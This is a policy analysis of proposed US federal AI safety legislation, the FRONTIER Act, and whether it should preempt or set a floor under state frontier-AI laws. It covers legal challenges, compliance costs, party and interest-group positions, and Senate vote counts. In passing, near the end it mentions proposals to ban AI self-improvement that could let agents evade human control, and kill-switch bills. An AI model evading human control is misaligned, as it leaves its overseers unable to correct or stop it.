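In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make a similar argument about safety frameworks, in which it has to explain when it considers a model dangerous and which safeguards it thinks are enough.

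The government would have good replies. Drug makers already have to publish their products' risks and listed companies their finances, and a safety framework describes the developer's own product and procedures. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's AB 2013, which requires training-data summaries, during a lawsuit in which xAI challenged the law partly on free-speech grounds. Requirements to file confidential incident reports are probably easier to defend, because governments routinely require companies to report accidents. The public frameworks seem to be the part of the bill most vulnerable to a legal challenge, though a court could well uphold them.

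If a court struck down the federal duties, the preemption clause might survive, because the July text has no provision linking the two. Courts normally remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest, unless Congress would not have wanted the rest on its own. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion about the federal sports-betting statute in *Murphy* and threw out the whole law. A court might reason the same way here, since the sponsors present preemption as matching the federal duties. But states would have to win that argument first, which could take years.

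The loss would be smaller than it appears, because the First Amendment binds states too. If Congress couldn't make a developer publish its framework, California probably couldn't either. But California could, for example, require plans that only a regulator reads. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause might block that, since it covers state rules on disclosing how developers assess catastrophic risk. If it did, developers would be subject to neither the federal duty nor the state alternative.

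Two additions would solve this. One would suspend preemption on a subject whenever a court blocks the federal duty on that subject, even by a temporary injunction, because injunctions can last for years. The other would create a replacement duty in advance, so that if a court struck down the publication requirement, developers would have to send the same framework to the under secretary in confidence. Congress included a similar backup procedure in a 1985 budget law in case courts rejected the law's method for cutting spending. The Supreme Court rejected that method the next year, and the backup took effect.

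### Federal rules that age

A federal ceiling also becomes more dangerous as its rules get older. The July text includes provisions meant to keep its standards current. The under secretary would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, and verifiers could lose their licenses if new technology made their methods obsolete.

But a yearly review may be too slow. Models progressed from AISI's small, weakly defended test network to its hardest one in five months. A safety standard written in April 2026 could therefore have been out of date by September, seven months before its next review.

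Only a new act of Congress could change other parts of the bill, including the ban on lowering the computing threshold and the preemption clause, which has no sunset. King, who supports the bill, wants the threshold to be adjustable in either direction. King also wants the bill to cover any general-purpose model that scores high enough on dangerous-capability tests chosen by the Commerce Department, however little computing its training took.

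King's changes would help only if officials used them. An under secretary who thought the risks were exaggerated could leave the threshold alone and choose easy tests. A sunset on preemption, like the three-year one in the June draft, is a better safeguard against inaction because it takes effect if Congress and the department do nothing. But Congress should let only the preemption clause expire. If the federal duties expired too, companies in states without frontier laws would have no rules.

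Three years is still a long time in AI. Congress could shorten the wait by letting a state apply to adopt a stricter rule, with approval automatic unless the Commerce Department gave good reasons for refusing within, say, 90 days. The Clean Air Act has long let California seek permission for stricter car-emission standards, which other states may then copy. But in 2025 Congress passed resolutions revoking several of those permissions, so a state could lose its permission if support in Washington faded. A floor avoids this problem because a state can respond to a new danger without federal permission.

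### What different state rules cost

Supporters of a ceiling argue that fifty sets of rules would waste developers' time and might contradict one another. King warns that contradictory rules could force companies to make separate products for different states or leave some states. An article in Lawfare about California's S.B. 1047 argued that Congress should preempt state regulation of model development in particular, because one state's rules would probably affect development nationwide.

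That concern is reasonable. A company can easily show different warnings to users in Ohio and Oregon, but training a separate frontier model for each state would be extremely expensive. If one state required a change to the model itself, the company would probably make it for everyone, including people in states whose legislatures had rejected that change.

So far, though, the three frontier laws are very similar. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 when someone is in imminent danger, can meet all three states' deadlines with much the same report. State laws would truly conflict if one required developers to publish details of their biological tests and another prohibited it. Congress would then need to choose, but it could pass a rule on publishing dangerous information instead of a general ceiling on state AI rules.

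No one appears to have measured the cost of complying with the three frontier laws. The best-known figure on differing state laws is a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. It is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws, which cover a handful of developers rather than the huge numbers of ordinary businesses that privacy laws cover. The estimate was also projected from a few laws to all fifty states.

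As a rough estimate, suppose each state's frontier law required a developer to employ ten extra people at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. If all fifty states passed one, the total would be $150 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. The real cost would probably be lower, because developers could reuse much of the work for one state in another. It would be higher if states required different tests, since testing uses skilled researchers and expensive computing.

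The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on the *use* of AI. A firm with 15 employees that sells hiring software in thirty states may have to study thirty different rules on automated decisions, and it can't spread the cost over billions in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would relieve the companies best able to afford fifty sets of rules, but it leaves most laws on the use of AI in place, so the small firm would still have to deal with all thirty.

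### What a state backstop is worth

The main argument for keeping state authority is that states act when Congress doesn't. Roll Call quoted ARI's Brad Carson, who called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during two decades when Congress had stalled. The record on frontier AI supports him. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, and Congress has not passed a comparable law.

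State laws can also help people elsewhere. Ziosi argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If California's regulators find a good way to check safety frameworks, Congress can copy it. A mistake in the state's method would also be easier to correct than one in a federal statute.

State authority is useful as a backstop only if states are able and willing to use it, and California's SB 53 is much weaker than the bill its governor vetoed. A strong federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules could therefore protect people better than three modest state laws, at least until circumstances changed.

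The value of state authority as a backstop depends on how likely the federal system is to fail. A generous estimate is that a federal ceiling would save each of five large developers $150 million a year, or $750 million altogether. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, losing state authority would cost more than it saved if it raised the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a pandemic that did $13 trillion of harm, an increase of about 0.006 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can estimate such small changes reliably, but savings on paperwork are a weak reason for a ceiling if state laws reduce the largest risks even slightly.

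The FRONTIER Act would preserve part of the backstop by letting state attorneys general enforce its federal rules. If the Commerce Department ignored a developer that refused to hire a verifier, a state could sue. However, the US attorney general could pause that suit by bringing a federal case over the same violations. The state could resume its suit only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore end the state's suit by filing its own case and settling it for a small penalty. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement and requiring a judge to find the penalty adequate before the state lost its claim.

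## Who supports and opposes each combination

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Republicans hold 53 seats until January, so they would need at least seven Democrats to pass a national AI law, as *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (AI & Tech Brief, 2026) noted in March. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the next Congress, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). A federal floor that every Democrat supported would then need four Republicans, while a federal ceiling that every Republican supported would need 16 Democrats. Democrats will also control the House, where bills need only a simple majority. A floor would therefore be easier to pass in the next Congress, but President Trump wants Congress to preempt state laws, so he would be more likely to veto a floor than a ceiling.

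### The White House and congressional Republicans

Preemption is the White House's clearest demand. Senator Ted Cruz called it "an important priority of the president" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. In its March framework, the administration argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

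Trump is less clear about which federal rules he would accept in return. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Trump would probably sign only a bill that he sees as guardrails rather than robust regulation, and it is unclear outside the White House where he draws that line.

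Republican leaders in Congress mostly share the president's priorities. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Cruz's 2025 plan would have let companies request two-year waivers from some federal regulations, and one of its five pillars was to "prevent burdensome state AI regulations" (Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025)). A year later, Cruz was negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, so at least one leading supporter of preemption will consider federal duties in exchange for it.

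Other Republicans object to preemption itself. In May 2025 the House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for it. Less than two weeks later, she said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. Someone who thinks states should govern themselves may oppose a ceiling even if it comes with strong federal rules.

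Senator Marsha Blackburn had a different objection. When she abandoned the compromise on the moratorium, she said Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. That position leaves room for preemption once those protections pass.

Some populists on the right also want more federal oversight. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium and wrote the bill on federal testing with Senator Richard Blumenthal. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". In September Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly" as Senator Bernie Sanders. Both men distrust AI companies, but that may not be enough to keep them allied in a vote on taxes or data centers.

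### Democrats and state officials

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, does not reject all preemption. She was the lead Democratic negotiator on AI when Republicans twice tried to preempt state laws in 2025. In March 2026 she was still "committed to developing a federal standard that works", AI & Tech Brief reported. By September she opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. A stronger federal standard could therefore win her support.

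House Democrats disagree more among themselves. AI & Tech Brief reported in March that party leader Hakeem Jeffries and others in the leadership were highly skeptical of the White House framework. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group of Democrats pursuing compromise and another sweeping regulation. In September, Jeffries cited Representative Lori Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, even though her bill's preemption clause had made it unpopular with some Democrats.

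State officials from both parties have opposed broad preemption. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general signed a letter to Congress against the moratorium. The next month, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove it. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones, so the letters don't show how these officials would respond to the FRONTIER Act. Attorneys general might find the act easier to accept because they could enforce its rules.

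### AI companies and their employees

AI companies generally prefer a single national standard, but they disagree about how much regulation to accept in return. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to give companies relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt, and in September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. Anthropic's leaked 2026 draft would still override some state laws. The company seems willing to accept federal safety laws in place of state ones, and its critics mainly object that the federal ones would be too weak.

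NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort behind the June draft and liked its sections on education and the workforce. But it complained that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, so the audit provisions put its support at risk.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. None of the preemption bargains would provide this. The letter is an argument for federal action, because only the federal government can negotiate with other countries, but the effort wouldn't require Congress to override any state law.

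The letter is good evidence that some employees, not only outside critics, are concerned about loss of control. It is weaker evidence of what employees in general think, because those who disagreed had no reason to sign.

Public warnings from individual employees had a faster effect. In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from the companies' products, and Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in Congress within a week. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a Senate committee on AI after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of a rush to build AI that can improve itself (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, Senator Gallego's office). Johnson still indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess.

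### Safety groups, child-safety groups and unions

Safety groups support federal rules on catastrophic risk but oppose most of the preemption clauses attached to them. The week Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released their June draft, the advocacy group ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI, where Bullock works, thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

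Child-safety groups mostly want to protect state laws on chatbots and social media. Common Sense Media, one of the largest, campaigned against the 2025 moratorium. They have less at stake if federal law preempts only state rules on catastrophic risk, as long as they trust courts to read the preemption narrowly.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also opposed the moratorium. Unions have won more on AI from states, including disclosure rules in Connecticut and California, than from Congress. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause doesn't cover employers, so unions would lose little under it, but they would gain nothing from the bill either.

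The last column of this table is a judgment about what each group might accept. Few of them have made such an offer publicly.

| Group | Main aim | Main objection | Possible trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Preempt state laws | Heavy federal regulation | Modest safety rules with a ceiling |
| Pro-preemption Republicans | Preempt state laws | Rules that slow AI companies | A duty of care with a ceiling |
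| States'-rights and populist Republicans | Keep state authority; protect children | Federal ceilings | Federal testing with a floor |
| Democratic leaders | Binding federal rules | Weak rules with a ceiling | A floor, or strong rules with a narrow ceiling |
| State officials | Keep power to legislate | Broad preemption | A narrow ceiling that states help enforce |
| AI developers | One national standard | Different rules in each state | Safety duties with a ceiling |
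| Safety groups | Outside checks on developers | Preemption without strong rules | Narrow preemption once federal rules work |
| Child-safety groups | Keep state chatbot laws | Preemption that reaches those laws | A ceiling on catastrophic risk only |
| Unions | Protect workers | Preemption; measures without penalties | Enforceable worker rules with a floor |

### The June draft as a package

The June draft included something for many different members in order to build a majority. Samp and colleagues list the subjects it took from existing bipartisan bills, including cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centers. The sponsors of those bills might support a larger bill that contained their own. The draft also ordered a study of federal pressure on AI companies over their models' output, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on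 AI*, calls a major conservative priority.

The sponsors' omissions also show whose votes they wanted. The draft didn't address discrimination by AI models, a subject that Zweifel-Keegan says had become anathema to Republican lawmakers. It omitted copyright, although the White House wanted Congress to consider ways for artists and publishers to negotiate payment from AI companies. It omitted child safety because a House committee was already working on a separate package of bills.

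The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner. Its safety rules made companies worry about audits but didn't persuade safety groups to accept preemption. Its worker measures were mostly studies and notices without new penalties, so unions had little reason to support a bill that also took authority from the states.

Some additions to the draft brought their own disputes. One would have extended through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Roll Call noted that political objections to the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency had already helped hold up a long-term renewal of that law. Members of Congress with no strong view on frontier AI could therefore oppose the draft because they object to that agency.

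### The FRONTIER Act and the move toward a floor

The sponsors responded in July with the FRONTIER Act, which dropped most of the package. ARI was pleased that the bill addressed some critical concerns but still wanted changes to the preemption clause. It also objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model justified the danger.

Narrowing the bill reduced the opposition but didn't produce a majority. In mid-September Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to move. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start", which may reassure members who want to deal with jobs or child safety later, but won't reassure anyone who expects Congress to pass only one AI law this decade.

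Trahan's November revisions would turn the bill's ceiling on state AI rules into a floor, so states could pass stricter ones. That should please safety groups and states'-rights Republicans, but it removes the limit on state laws, which is what the White House most wants from a federal law. Representative Celeste Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE AI Act shows that at least one House Republican will support a floor. Democrats won't need many Republican votes in the House next year, but they will in the Senate.

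### Why the Senate talks stalled

The Senate negotiators started with a smaller bill that focused on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and left out jobs and most other subjects. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Senator Amy Klobuchar had worked together on an AI accountability bill that a committee approved in the previous Congress, and aides told Roll Call that the new bill would build on it. Cruz joined them on the new bill.

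The central dispute was about who would test those models. Stan reported that Klobuchar would accept only an agreement that made developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). A developer could answer that request with its own tests and a report, while government testers might find something the developer had missed or chosen not to disclose.

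The government's power to block models was also unsettled. Cantwell, who wasn't part of the talks, made her concerns public on September 9, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a wider disagreement over how far the law should go. Each safety measure the negotiators removed made the bill's override of state laws harder to accept for someone like Cantwell, who judges preemption by the strength of the federal rules.

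The approaching election made agreement less likely. Senator John Barrasso, the Republican whip, said in mid-September that he didn't expect a vote, citing other priorities and the limited time left. On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

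Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried an even smaller bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by companies. He planned to seek unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely in the lame-duck session.

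Supporters of a kill switch disagree about who should have the power to stop a model. A House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a kill switch, as Kennedy's version would, but would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Kennedy's version leaves that decision to the company. The same disagreement divided the Thune talks.

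The election then gave the two parties opposite incentives. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee's chair in January, so December is his last chance to write the bill as chairman, while Democrats can expect better terms if they wait. No markup of the Senate bill appears to have followed by early December.

Waiting isn't obviously better for Democrats, though. Suppose a December compromise had a 60% chance of becoming law, while a January bill would do twice as much good but had only a 20% chance because of the veto. The compromise would be worth more on average, 0.6 against 0.4. If the January bill's chance were 40%, waiting would be better. Senators who agree on policy could disagree about whether to wait because they guess differently about what Trump will sign.

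### When another subject gains or loses votes

Adding a subject to a bill attracts members who care about it and gives others a reason to object. It also widens the dispute over preemption if the bill sets a ceiling on that subject too. Suppose a safety bill has 57 of the 60 votes it needs to overcome a Senate filibuster, and adding rules on chatbots for children would attract five more senators. If the new rules are a floor, perhaps one supporter leaves because companies complain, and the bill passes with 61 votes. If they are a ceiling, senators from states with stricter chatbot laws may leave as well. If seven supporters leave, the bill fails with 55 votes.

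Child safety probably attracts the most support, but it has its own bills, sponsors and long-running disputes. It can compete with catastrophic risk for legislative time even when the two are in separate bills. Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a committee markup on AI to concentrate on child-safety legislation, according to Stan. But a bill that omits child safety is easier to attack if its preemption clause might reach state laws on the subject. Steinhauser complained that state laws already did far more for children and consumers than the June draft did.

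Provisions on job loss could attract unions and some populist Republicans. Hawley and Senator Mark Warner already have a bill on reporting AI layoffs. But strong worker measures need money or penalties, and each brings opponents who may not object to safety rules. Barring states from setting stricter layoff-notice rules than the federal ones would please large employers but displace state laws that unions support. A weak measure avoids most of these objections but gives unions little reason to support the bill.

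Money for workers could also go into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but rules on safety plans and audits could not. Democrats could try to fund wage insurance with 51 votes while seeking 60 for a separate bill on catastrophic risk. If they combined the two, the money would also need 60 votes. The president could veto any of these bills.

Rules on catastrophic risk have fewer natural supporters than rules on child safety or jobs, and some Republicans think the risk is exaggerated. But only three states have frontier laws, and those laws are similar. A narrow federal ceiling on such laws would displace little that anyone depends on today, so catastrophic risk is the easiest of the three subjects on which to trade preemption for federal rules. The trade becomes harder if more states pass frontier laws, or if any state passes a much stricter one.

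### What the public thinks

Polls show broad concern about AI, but few ask people to choose between the combinations before Congress. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. The question didn't separate catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic, from job loss, so the results don't show which risks people want a law to cover.

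In March 2026, Quinnipiac University polled about 1,400 adults on whether advances in AI would increase or decrease the number of job opportunities, or make little difference. Seventy percent expected a decrease, up from 56% a year earlier. This result doesn't show whether they would prefer layoff notices, retraining or a tax on automation.

A 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults came closer to the choice Congress faces on safety. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The result probably overstates support for any particular bill, because Gallup didn't tell respondents what the rules would cost or who would write them.

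Preemption is also unpopular when pollsters describe it as blocking the states. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found in late 2025 that 57% opposed Congress stopping states from regulating AI and 19% supported it. But a voter could oppose a ban on state laws and still accept a national safety standard that replaced three of those laws. A question about "one clear national standard" instead of "fifty different laws" would probably get a more favorable answer. Neither wording alone is good evidence of public opinion on the FRONTIER Act.

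### Campaign spending

Political committees with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future supports a national framework and opposes what it considers a patchwork of state laws. It raised $125 million in 2025, and its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Its founders are Carson, the president of ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah.

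In November 2025, Leading the Future picked Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Governor Hochul still signed the act the next month. Other industry pressure may better explain why lawmakers later amended it.

The March 2026 primaries gave neither side a clear victory. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First spent about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, a leader of the House Democrats' commission on AI, who narrowly won. In the Illinois Democratic primaries for the House, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

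These results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Both sides supported candidates in both parties, and many of their advertisements were about other subjects, such as immigration or Trump. The spending may matter more for its effect on sitting members of Congress. A representative who sees a political committee spend $2 million against a colleague may avoid the subject of AI, even if the colleague wins.

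Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, named AI safety, affordability and accountability as the three priorities on which he thought voters would judge the party before 2028, even though Democrats' victory in November wasn't a vote on AI. This gives Democrats, who face a presidential election in two years, a reason to pass a bill rather than hold out for an ideal one.

### The committee dispute and the new Senate leadership

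Hickenlooper made that argument in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new Senate majority (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The letter asks for a "day-one plan" that would include third-party evaluation, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for holding AI companies accountable. It also suggests that the Senate consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. The letter mentions young people losing access to entry-level jobs, but it proposes no specific measure on jobs and takes no position on preemption.

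Hickenlooper also proposed a Select Committee on AI, which would work alongside the Senate's existing committees. Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee with members from both chambers. According to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, Van Hollen also wanted mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers, a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control, and protections for workers. He complained that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Senate Democrats were more broadly debating how to establish guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

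A new committee could speed up AI legislation if it had the power to write bills. In 2002, the House created a select committee to assemble the bill that established the Department of Homeland Security, using recommendations from the committees that normally handled each subject. A similar committee for AI could combine safety rules from Commerce with worker measures from the labor and tax committees. The House's 2019 climate committee could hold hearings and publish recommendations, but other committees had to draft the laws. An AI committee with the same limits might delay legislation, because members could wait for its report.

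Existing committee leaders have reason to resist giving up control. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where she could write a bill herself. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation" covering risks to national security, workers and consumers. Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee to House Democratic leaders, Solender reported.

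Senate Democrats chose Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Both candidates promised to regulate AI, so the vote probably matters more for the Senate's rules than for AI policy. Stanton notes that Van Hollen wanted to adjust the filibuster, and Schumer's victory makes it more likely that an AI bill will still need 60 votes. Schumer's leadership team includes Warner and Sanders, so senators who want action on jobs will have a say in what "comprehensive" means.

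### Investigations and the veto

Democrats can investigate without Trump's approval. They will gain subpoena power on January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). They could demand internal test results from AI developers, or the evidence behind the June order against Anthropic. These documents might persuade some Republicans that the danger is serious, or some Democrats that officials had exaggerated it.

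A planned investigation of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could complicate the FRONTIER Act. The July bill would make the commerce secretary the only official who could suspend a dangerous model. In November Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of what he called abuse of power by Lutnick. Democrats who distrust Lutnick may now want earlier court review or an independent agency, but the White House has told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI.

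In the Senate, the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto if all 100 senators voted. Some Republicans are also concerned about AI, but no AI safety bill has yet drawn that much Republican support.

Democrats could instead offer Trump a ceiling on state rules limited to catastrophic risk, in return for strong federal rules, and leave jobs and child safety to the states or to separate bills. They would lose the support of states'-rights Republicans, and of some safety groups if the federal rules were weak. Trump's relationship with Schumer may make bargaining difficult. Before the leadership vote, Trump wrote that it would be "very hard" to work with Schumer, but afterward he said Schumer deserved the job.

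The other possibility is to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Both parties would need to agree on the text, and Republicans tried this with preemption in 2025 and failed. Trump might also still veto the bill. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto.
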